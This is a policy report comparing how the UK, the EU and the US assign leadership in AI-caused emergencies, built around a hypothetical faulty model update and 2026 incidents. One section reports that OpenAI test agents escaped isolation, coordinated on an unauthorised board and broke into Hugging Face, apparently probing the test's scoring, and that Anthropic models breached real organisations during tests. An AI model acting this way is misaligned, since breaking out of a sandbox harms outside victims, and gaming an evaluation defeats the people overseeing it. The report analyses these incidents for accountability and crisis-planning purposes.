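The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, called on the government to abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies, which reach into almost every part of government and society (Markson, 2025, *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*). The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for these emergencies.

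The recommendation was based on what had gone wrong before Covid-19. The health department led planning for a pandemic, but a pandemic also closes schools, businesses and borders, and one ministry could not oversee or direct the preparations of all the others. The recommendation was therefore mainly about who prepares for an emergency, and it would have taken responsibility for the largest risks away from single departments.

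The government replied in early 2025 and carried out part of the change that April, when it updated its crisis manual, the Amber Book, for the first time in more than a decade. The manual now has a category of whole-of-system crises, in which the Cabinet Office takes on a leadership role for the response. The Cabinet Office also co-sponsors the planning with the lead department that owns the risk, focusing particularly on how the response would work. The lead-department model therefore still applies, even to the worst crises.

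The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed this choice. In a Lords debate that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, an opposition peer noted that the government would keep lead departments for preparedness and that the Cabinet Office would have a central but supporting role in planning. Ministers therefore gave the centre more control over the response but left much of the preparation with departments, although the Inquiry had mainly criticised preparation.

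This compromise suits pandemics better than AI, because the health department is responsible for pandemics and the Cabinet Office can plan with it. Unless AI failures are among the few risks that the government withholds from the public list, the Cabinet Office has no obvious partner for co-sponsorship on AI. DSIT could take on the role, but someone would have to assign it.

In 2026 the Lords National Resilience Committee asked witnesses, including a former security minister, whether lead departments were still the right basis for responding to connected risks, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In its November report, the committee concluded that existing plans deal with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and neglect emergencies that happen together or trigger each other. It found dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected,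 and judged that leadership was missing.

The committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service rank, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). It wanted the minister in place within six months because current arrangements lacked "seniority", LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* reported. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the recommendations and pointed to measures already under way, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*.

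A resilience minister could make departments plan together for the failure of a shared AI model. However, the minister would not necessarily know anything about AI, and might become yet another contender to lead the emergency response when there were already several.

### The case for keeping lead departments

The main argument for the model is that departments already know their sectors. The health department knows which officials run the hospitals, which suppliers they use and which rules apply to them, and the Treasury has the same kind of knowledge of banks. A central team would have to gather this information during a crisis. For the same reason, the Amber Book includes a principle of continuity, under which people should respond to emergencies through their existing jobs and working methods.

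Owning a risk also gives a department some incentive to spend money on prevention, because its minister can expect to answer to Parliament for a failure. If the Cabinet Office owned every large risk, departments might leave prevention to it. Defenders can add that most emergencies have a main sector, and that the rules already bring in the centre for those that don't.

In the introduction to a progress report on the Resilience Action Plan, the UK's security minister wrote that the past year had involved numerous cross-government responses, to events ranging from conflict in the Middle East to cyber attacks and severe weather (UK Government, 2026). This could mean that departments already work together when they need to, or that a system designed around single departments now relies too often on exceptions. The number of responses alone can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how well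 they went.

Who should lead in an AI emergency depends largely on how the failure spreads. If a hospital's diagnostic tool goes wrong, the health department should lead, and handing the problem to the Cabinet Office would waste time. But if the fault lies in a model that banks and military depots also use, the health department has no particular reason to run the whole response. The government could deal with both cases at little cost by keeping lead departments, adding an entry for AI to the list, and having the Cabinet Office coordinate from the outset, as it does for storms. This would not give anyone new powers over the AI supplier.

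### The invented emergency under British rules

The table follows the emergency described earlier and assumes that officials use the existing rules.

| Hour | Likely lead | What would move the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The health department for hospitals in England, the Treasury for payments and the Ministry of Defence for depots | Someone connects the three failures |
| 6 | The Cabinet Office coordinates through COBR, because the overall lead is unclear | The Prime Minister's office names a lead department |
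| 24 | Probably the technology department or the health department, with the Cabinet Office still coordinating | Evidence of terrorism, which would bring in the Home Office |
| 72 | The Cabinet Office, if ministers treat this as a whole-of-system crisis; sector departments for recovery | The acute phase ends and ministers set up longer-term committees |

The first hand-over depends on someone noticing the pattern. Britain is better placed to do this than the United States, because the Cabinet Office has a unit that keeps watch around the clock and a National Situation Centre that pulls together data from departments. But a few wrong doses in one hospital would look like a local problem and might not reach either of them quickly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government plans to pass, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A faulty update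 that didn't involve an attack might fall outside that duty, depending on the final wording.

By hour 6 the Cabinet Office would be coordinating the response, and its officials would have to advise the Prime Minister's office on a lead department. DSIT could talk to the supplier with some understanding of the model and could call on the AI Security Institute. The health department could argue that patients were most at risk. Either choice is defensible, and the response could proceed before the decision is made because the Cabinet Office would coordinate it in the interim. The Lead Minister would also be responsible for resolving disputes between departments.

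Signs of an intruder at hour 24 would change less in the UK than in the US. The sector departments would keep their leads, so the NCSC could investigate without taking over. Proof of terrorism, however, would give the Home Office a strong claim to lead, and the government could end up changing the lead department just when technical staff most needed consistent instructions.

COBR could agree within an hour that the supplier should restore the old version, but its decision would bind ministers, not the supplier. Ministers would have to rely on persuasion, a regulator's existing powers or emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office rejected calls for a "last resort" authority that could halt AI models in an emergency, according to Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A government spokesperson argued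 that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing the models elsewhere. That is a fair objection to a national off switch for a dangerous model abroad, but it has less force here because British hospitals need a supplier to repair a service they already use.

Health is a devolved matter, so the Scottish and Welsh governments and the Northern Ireland Executive would lead for their own hospitals. COBR can invite their ministers, but the rule that binds UK ministers to its decisions does not apply to them. The supplier could therefore receive four different requests about hospitals alone, one from each government.

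By hour 72, the Prime Minister might replace COBR with longer-term committees, one for strategy and another for operations, as Boris Johnson did during the pandemic. Burnham could instead give the job to his AI Cabinet Committee. Its members would know the policy arguments about AI, but the officials they took over from would have spent three days learning which hospitals and banks were still running the faulty version.

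## Who would lead in the European Union?

The European Union (EU) has no body that can settle disputes among its 27 member states the way British ministers meeting in COBR can for the whole UK government. Its treaties leave national security to each country. In civil protection (rescue and disaster services), they let the EU support and coordinate national efforts but not replace them. If an AI emergency hit hospitals in France and Spain, a French body would lead in France and a Spanish one in Spain.

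The EU has channels for countries to share information, ask for help and agree on joint action. Each channel has its own trigger, and an AI emergency could activate several at once.

### The Council's crisis arrangements

The broadest channel is the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), which covers major crises of any kind, inside or outside the EU. It belongs to the Council, where ministers from the member states meet. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency normally decides whether to activate the IPCR, after consulting the affected countries, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the EU's foreign policy chief. A member state can also force activation by invoking the solidarity clause, a treaty promise of mutual help after a terrorist attack or disaster.

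The Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* describes three levels:

- In monitoring mode, countries and EU institutions post information on a shared web page. The Council of the EU does not count this as a true activation.
- In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write analytical reports. Together with the Council's own staff, they can start this mode themselves after consulting the presidency.
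- In full activation, the presidency also chairs crisis meetings of affected countries, EU institutions and experts, who prepare proposals for joint action.

These meetings are informal and produce no binding decisions. Ministers in the Council, or the heads of government in the European Council, still have to adopt the proposals, and they can do only what EU law already allows.

AI has featured in one activation of the EU's crisis mechanism. In April 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency, started information-sharing mode before the European elections. Heads of government had just called for cooperation against disinformation, including disinformation made with AI. According to Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak*, Cyprus used the same mode for a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, letting countries compare developments without involving their leaders.

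An AI emergency could qualify for the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) whatever its cause, but the Council presidency would have to judge it serious enough. A few wrong doses in two countries would be on a much smaller scale than the three crises for which the IPCR is now fully active: Russia's war against Ukraine, the situation in the Middle East and migration.

### The Cyber Blueprint

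For cyber emergencies, countries follow the Cyber Blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025. It is non-binding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Member States adopted European Commission proposal on EU Blueprint*. The Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) defines a cyber incident as "large-scale" if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two. As under the American directive, a faulty update could count even without an attacker, but a model that ran normally and gave dangerous advice might not.

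The response has three layers:

- At the technical layer, each country's computer incident response team shares its findings with the others, and together they look for the cause.
- At the operational layer, national cyber crisis authorities work through a network called EU-CyCLONe. It assesses the consequences, proposes ways to limit them and briefs politicians.
- At the political layer, the Council chooses the joint response, including any diplomatic measures. If the presidency has fully activated the IPCR, political coordination happens there.

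The technical and operational networks each decide for themselves whether to activate. The technical teams advise EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale, but they cannot make it act. A country that needs specialists can request them from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which should deploy them within 24 hours.

When an incident crosses sectors, the Commission should pass information between EU-CyCLONe and the other EU crisis bodies and propose options for a joint response plan. This role is the closest European match to the American National Coordinator, and it applies both before and during an emergency. But the Blueprint's annex lists about a dozen crisis mechanisms for health and none for digital infrastructure, IT service management or digital providers, the categories nearest to an AI supplier.

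Some of the tools are also unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, so countries may still rate the same incident differently. The institutions and networks aim to agree on a shared set of secure communication tools by the end of 2027.

### Disaster aid, health threats, banks and trade

A country that cannot cope with a disaster can ask for help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism. The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels passes on the request, and other countries offer teams and equipment. The centre is also the IPCR's 24-hour contact point. It could arrange field hospitals for a country whose hospitals had stopped working, but it has no obvious way to supply engineers who understand a private company's model.

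Health ministries have a separate channel under a 2022 EU law on serious cross-border threats to health. National authorities or the Commission post an alert on a shared warning system, and national officials coordinate their responses in a Health Security Committee. The Commission can also declare a public health emergency for the whole Union. The law covers threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin. A pathogen made with a chatbot's help would clearly qualify. Wrong doses from hospital software might qualify as a threat of unknown origin, but only until engineers found the fault.

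Financial authorities have been building the Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF) to help them communicate and coordinate when a technology failure in several countries threatens the whole financial system. The framework was still under development when the Council adopted the Blueprint. Separate EU rules cover the supervision of critical technology suppliers to banks.

The 2024 Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act protects the movement of goods, services and people during a crisis. The Council can activate a vigilance mode, or an emergency mode for worse disruption, on a proposal from the Commission. The Act excludes medical devices and financial services, so it would leave much of the harm in hospitals and banks uncovered. The Blueprint's annex lists the Act only beside food production.

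| Channel | Who activates it | What it covers | Would an AI cause trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCR | The Council presidency, or a country that invokes the solidarity clause | Major crises of any kind | Yes, if the effects are serious enough |
| Cyber Blueprint | Each network, for itself | Large-scale cyber incidents | Yes, if the model corrupts data or disrupts services. Doubtful if it only gives harmful advice |
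| Civil Protection Mechanism | A country that asks for help | Disasters | The cause is irrelevant, but other countries must have something useful to send |
| Health threat rules | National health authorities or the Commission | Biological, chemical, environmental and unknown threats | Yes for an AI-assisted pathogen. Doubtful for faulty software |
| EU-SCICF | Financial authorities | Technology failures that threaten the financial system | Yes, if banks in several countries fail together |
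| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | The Council, on a Commission proposal | Disruption to the movement of goods, services and people | Only through its effects on trade |

### Two ways to report an AI incident

None of these channels opens simply because an AI system caused the emergency. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has rules triggered by AI incidents, but they cover reporting and do not assign anyone to lead a response.

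The first reporting route is for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps run a power grid or forms part of a medical device. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, reports a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if the incident may have killed someone. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation. According to the law firm Freshfields, the national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

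Almost nobody has to use this route yet. The reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

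The second route is already in effect. It covers general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for foundation models) that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone either date.

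The law requires these reports "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, gives specific deadlines for the first report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cyber breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
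- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of such systems that are high-risk will report directly to the AI Office, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. The Office can inspect these companies' premises and order them to explain their systems. But it may use information collected this way only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make the information harder to share with a crisis network. The Blueprint lists the Commission, but not the AI Office, among the crisis actors, so the Office's specialists would have to contribute through their Commission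 colleagues.

Companies seem to be talking to the AI Office in its first months of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the Commission on hacking incidents involving their models before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also sent an incident report about agents that had used a German developers' wiki as their own noticeboard between May and July. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether it was prompt.

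*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The earlier briefings had apparently not answered these basic questions. An official managing an emergency would need the answers on the first day.

### The invented emergency in two countries

Suppose the faulty or tampered update from the earlier example reaches hospitals and banks in Belgium and the Netherlands, and military depots in Belgium. At hour 0, each country's health and finance authorities lead in their own sectors.

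EU law would soon require several reports. Hospitals must warn their national cyber authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Banks report major technology failures to their financial supervisors under separate rules. The company that makes the prescribing assistant reports to each country's medical device regulator, and the model's supplier reports to the AI Office. Even if only one hospital and one bank reported in each country, seven offices would each receive a report about the same update. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would add little reporting even after August 2028, because the Act leaves most medical device incidents to the existing device rules. The depots might file no report, since the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes.

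The office that understands the model best could be the last to receive the supplier's report. The Code of Practice would give the supplier ten days to report if patients died, and five if an intruder had breached the supplier's systems. The two-day limit applies only to serious and irreversible failures of critical infrastructure, and hospitals working on paper might not meet that test. The supplier could therefore follow the code without having reported by hour 72, though recent experience suggests it would probably call earlier.

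By hour 6, engineers have traced the failures to one update. Because the failures affect two countries, this is a large-scale incident, so both cyber networks can activate and their members can start matching the reports. This is better than two governments telephoning each other. But the Dutch want to restore the old version of the model immediately, while the Belgians want to copy the running system first because investigators suspect that someone tampered with the depots.

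No crisis body can resolve this disagreement with an order. Dutch and Belgian authorities may be able to make hospitals in their own countries stop using the software. EU-CyCLONe can propose a compromise, and the presidency can invite both governments to a meeting. The AI Office can demand information, but the Commission's power to restrict a model is part of an enforcement procedure that lawmakers did not design for decisions within hours. The supplier therefore chooses between the two governments' requests. If its systems allow, it could restore the old version in one country and wait in the other, which would satisfy both governments but leave some Belgian patients at risk for longer.

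At hour 24, evidence of an intruder brings in national police and intelligence services, which can ask Europol, the EU's police agency, for help. Belgium may decide that the depots are a matter of national security and tell the Dutch little about them. By hour 72 the presidency would have good reason to use at least the IPCR's information-sharing mode, which would give 27 governments a common account of events. The Belgian and Dutch health ministers would still answer to their own parliaments, and neither parliament could call a witness who had been in charge of the whole response.

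### Arguments over the layered design

Most published criticism concerns reporting, not who leads. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) complains more broadly that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other groups accepted the rules but objected that the strictest ones depend on what providers declare. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

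Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, found a different weakness in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. The guidance assumed that one system causes each incident, but several AI systems can react to each other and cause harm that none would have caused alone. The paper's example was the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. The same assumption could hinder officials in the invented emergency, because each report would describe one product's failure, while the common cause would be in the underlying model the products share.

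Defenders reply that the second layer fills a gap. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not address a single model that supports thousands of products. As Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, lawmakers added separate duties for model providers during the negotiations. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for rules of this kind, but his point holds for the invented emergency, because without the second layer the Act would not require the supplier to tell anyone in Brussels about its model's failure. Christoph (2026) adds in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that incident reports are most useful in combination with the Act's safety tests and documentation, because they show what the tests missed. That benefit mostly comes after an emergency.

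The main British argument for lead departments, that they already know their sectors, also supports national leadership in the EU. Unlike a Commission official, a Dutch ministry can lawfully instruct Dutch hospitals and answers to Dutch voters. The Blueprint also warns against creating sectoral bodies that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work. These are good reasons to leave hospitals and banks to national authorities, but they are weaker for the supplier, whose decision about a single update would affect patients in both countries.

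## Who took charge in the AI incidents governments have already faced?

Nothing on the scale of the invented emergency happened in 2026. But in June Australia had an AI incident involving its public health insurance scheme, in July AI agents broke into an American company, and in November the United States had a week of outages that many people suspected AI had caused. In both American cases, the companies and agencies that owned the affected systems did most of the repairs. The federal government was slower to explain what had happened and to find out whether it could happen elsewhere.

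### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

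Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in late August. So for nine days after the attack began, the company best placed to stop the agents did not know they were responsible. An FBI investigator during that time would have had good reason to suspect criminals or a foreign government.

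On paper, federal officials had a plan for this in PPD-41, under which the FBI would investigate and CISA would help the victim. A break-in by AI agents fits the directive's definition of a cyber incident, but it is less clear that the attack was "significant", because the main victim was one company.

Little federal response was visible. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reported two months after the attack that Washington had offered almost no substantive response to a summer of warnings about AI agents. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, spoke at a cyber security conference that September without directly addressing the agents that had broken loose. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, told the reporters that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president. Garcia had left in June, before the attack, so he was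 describing the general mood and not the handling of this case. The article is also mostly about policy, and FBI or CISA staff may have been helping Hugging Face without the public knowing.

The visible action came from companies and outside researchers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

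In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such inquiries can establish whether a company behaved badly, but they cannot stop agents that are still running. Congress also had difficulty settling who should lead because, as Sanger and Volz point out, AI affects jobs, defence and technology, and no single committee is the obvious one to take it on.

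In the Hugging Face case, the companies contained the attack, perhaps as well as any agency could have. But nobody in government publicly took on the job of asking whether other companies' agents were doing the same thing, and some were. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A lead agency with the right contacts could have asked every large AI developer that question on 21 July.

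### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian incident, in June 2026, involved access to an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only after a delay, and a parliamentary hearing considered the case in October.

Choosing a lead agency should have been easier here than in the cases The Strategist discussed when it argued that AI incidents don't fit Australia's list of hazards. Improper access to a government portal affects a system's confidentiality, so it meets Australia's definition of a cyber incident. Australia has had a National Cyber Security Coordinator since 2023 to bring agencies together after major cyber incidents. A separate agency, Services Australia, runs Medicare payments and deals with patients.

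But a coordinator cannot start work on an incident until someone reports it, so the delay in reporting was also a gap. A dedicated AI plan of the kind proposed in The Strategist would not have closed it unless the plan also made someone report sooner. The delay does not show whether officials worked together well once they knew.

### A week of American outages

In November 2026, technology failures hit American email, air travel, banking and intelligence within six days. Each operator gave its own explanation. Hanson (2026), *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* report the main ones.

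| Date | What failed | The operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and office services, worldwide | A defect left by a fix in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity already offline |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide | Two sites flooded an old network with data. At one of them a contractor had been installing a new router |
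| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | Systems at United Airlines | No detailed cause, but no sign of a cyber attack |
| 17 November | Apple services, including Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

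The flight stoppage did the most visible damage. It lasted more than four hours, and the FAA counted 12,462 cancellations that day but cautioned that the stoppage had not caused all of them.

### What might have caused the outages

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to a rush of software repairs, known as patches, that AI had helped bring on. AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did, so companies and agencies hurry to install patches. To do that, they have to restart their systems, and some fail in the process. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

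According to a Washington Sun report cited in the same article, bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried patches had caused the outages. The report relies on three unnamed sources, and Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the NSA outage. Clayton said on television that the agency had been patching a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Mother Jones said researchers had found the flaw with heavy help from AI, and called the NSA outage the only one that anyone had publicly and explicitly tied to AI. But The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites reporting by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw.

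The patching explanation is a poor fit for the flight stoppage. IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down* reports that the FAA initially found that its network had been receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that the router at the Arkansas site was part of planned work by its contractor, L3Harris. The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* cites a New York Post report that L3Harris in December blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre cable. L3Harris was explaining its own equipment's failure, so an independent investigator would want to check its account.

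Another reason AI came under suspicion in the FAA case was that the agency had launched an AI system called SMART nationwide three days before the stoppage, as The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* noted. Officials denied that SMART had played any part.

Microsoft's account is the most detailed, and it describes an ordinary bug. The July fix contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load, and the company's tests missed it partly because they focused on weaker hardware. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft's report does not link the fix to a flaw found by AI, and a company executive said AI tools had not caused the outage.

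T. J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures were statistically improbable as a coincidence and that a shared supplier, update or dependency was more likely. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out. One weakness in Marlin's argument is that large companies have outages all the time, and reporters were looking for them after the flight stoppage. A rush of patching could also make failures more common without a single fault linking them.

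If Clayton is right, AI affected the outages only indirectly, by putting people in a hurry. The NSA failure would then be a borderline AI shock, and the others would probably not be AI shocks. The week was still a good test, because officials had to respond before they knew what role AI had played.

### Three officials, three accounts

Clayton, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin all tried to reassure the public, but while they agreed about hackers, they disagreed about AI.

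| Official | What he said had happened | How sure he was that it was not an attack | The part AI played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | Separate outages, linked to maintenance and technical changes | "Fairly confident" on 17 November, and firmer before Congress the next day | It finds flaws faster, so people must patch faster |
| Rubio | Unrelated failures, each with its own cause | "Zero evidence" of a hostile actor | Would not speculate, and referred reporters to the companies |
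| Mullin | On 13 November, new technology had overwhelmed the system. On 16 November, AI might be responsible. On 18 November, no sign of hacking | 98 per cent | Possibly the direct cause, on the word of an unnamed contact |

In a Fox News interview, Mullin attributed his AI theory to an industry contact, who had told him that programs able to write and repair their own code could set off further changes elsewhere and overwhelm older systems (IBTimes UK, *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory*, 2026). He also said that CISA, which is part of his department, believed the incidents were unrelated and saw no sign of an attack. He did not identify any program that had behaved as his contact described.

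If Clayton was right that hurried patching was the problem, companies needed to test patches for longer and install them in stages, but if Mullin was right that AI tools were rewriting live systems, they needed to switch the tools off. Doing so might have disabled the software that was finding their security flaws, while hackers went on using similar tools to look for them.

Rubio's and Clayton's accounts were also more compatible than they sounded. Rubio told reporters that the failures were "completely unrelated", according to CBS News' *Rubio says there's "zero evidence" recent tech outages are related*. Clayton agreed that they were separate, but he described a pressure that several institutions shared, which implied that there would be more outages. A listener who heard only Rubio would have had no reason to expect them.

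Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who oversees the FAA, added to the confusion. According to Marlin, his department attributed the flight stoppage first to a copper wire, then to a supplier, an overloaded network and a router. Some of these changes were probably honest revisions as engineers learned more, and on 17 November Duffy said that the root cause was not yet clear.

On the same day that Rubio and Clayton ruled out an attack, Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, objected to companies doing the same. He asked how they could know it wasn't an attack if they didn't know the cause. His objection is fair for statements made in the first hours but weaker for those made several days later, because investigators can search a network for intruders before anyone has worked out why a router failed.

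The White House saw the problem too, according to The Daily Beast, which reported that chief of staff Stephen Miller was unhappy with Mullin's television appearances and told Rubio and Clayton to take over explaining the crisis. The Daily Beast is openly hostile to Mullin and gives the story second-hand, but Rubio and Clayton both spoke publicly the day after his interview, which fits its account. When Mullin and Clayton testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November alongside the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* described their message as consistent.

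### Who had authority, and who used it

Each operator restored its own systems. The FAA had clear authority to stop flights and used it quickly. It also switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations. According to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026), Mullin called the stoppage a success because thousands of planes landed safely. That measure leaves out the passengers who spent the weekend in airports, but the purpose of the order was safety.

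It was harder to tell who was responsible for the whole picture. On 17 November Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director and therefore the National Coordinator for critical infrastructure, said at a conference that his agency had found no malicious activity behind the flight stoppage. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that he otherwise referred a reporter's questions about the stoppage to Mullin and Duffy, and a question about the NSA to the Defense Department. Those referrals follow the rules, which leave each system with its owner, but they also meant that the official whose job was to look for connections between sectors left it to others to explain whether there were any.

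Some coordination did take place. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports Raia's testimony that FBI cyber teams had been involved in the investigations from the first day and that the bureau would keep working with the Department of Homeland Security and Clayton's office. PPD-41 gives these three bodies standing lead roles. On 18 November Vice President JD Vance cancelled an appearance in New York to attend meetings in Washington about the outages. His office did not say who else attended or what was on the agenda, according to Fakti.bg's *Vance Skips Key New York Meeting Due to Series of Technology Outages*.

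No public record shows that anyone convened a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body for significant incidents. The flight stoppage alone probably met the threshold, since it harmed the economy and public confidence, and two of the usual agencies could have asked for a group. But the directive counts several incidents together only if they are related, and officials had decided these were not. They may also have seen no need for one when every operator was already repairing its own system.

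The group might have been most useful for agreeing on one public explanation, with the uncertain parts identified, before Mullin went on television. But it would have had no power to stop a cabinet secretary from saying what he liked.

As far as outsiders can judge, the repairs were handled adequately. Officials' roles overlapped in explaining the incidents to the public, and several spoke for the government with different accounts of AI's part. There was also a gap after the systems came back. Hanson reported that no federal agency had published an account examining the failures together. The FAA and its contractor were investigating the flight stoppage, Microsoft had written its own report, and the NSA had issued a short statement. CISA evidently compared the incidents, because it told Mullin that they were unrelated. It has not published its reasoning, so nobody outside government can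 check whether it looked for a shared supplier or only for a shared attacker.

On 18 November, Senator Chuck Schumer asked President Trump and Clayton to set up a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report to Congress by 1 December. Mullin said his department would follow up by arranging a call with companies about warning customers before large updates, but he gave no date or list of participants.

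The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry, used to review serious cyber incidents and publish its findings. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, during the board's investigation into Chinese hacking, and nobody has replaced them. Even when it was active, the board could not compel witnesses, and none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accidental outage. The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee had also complained that it lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest.

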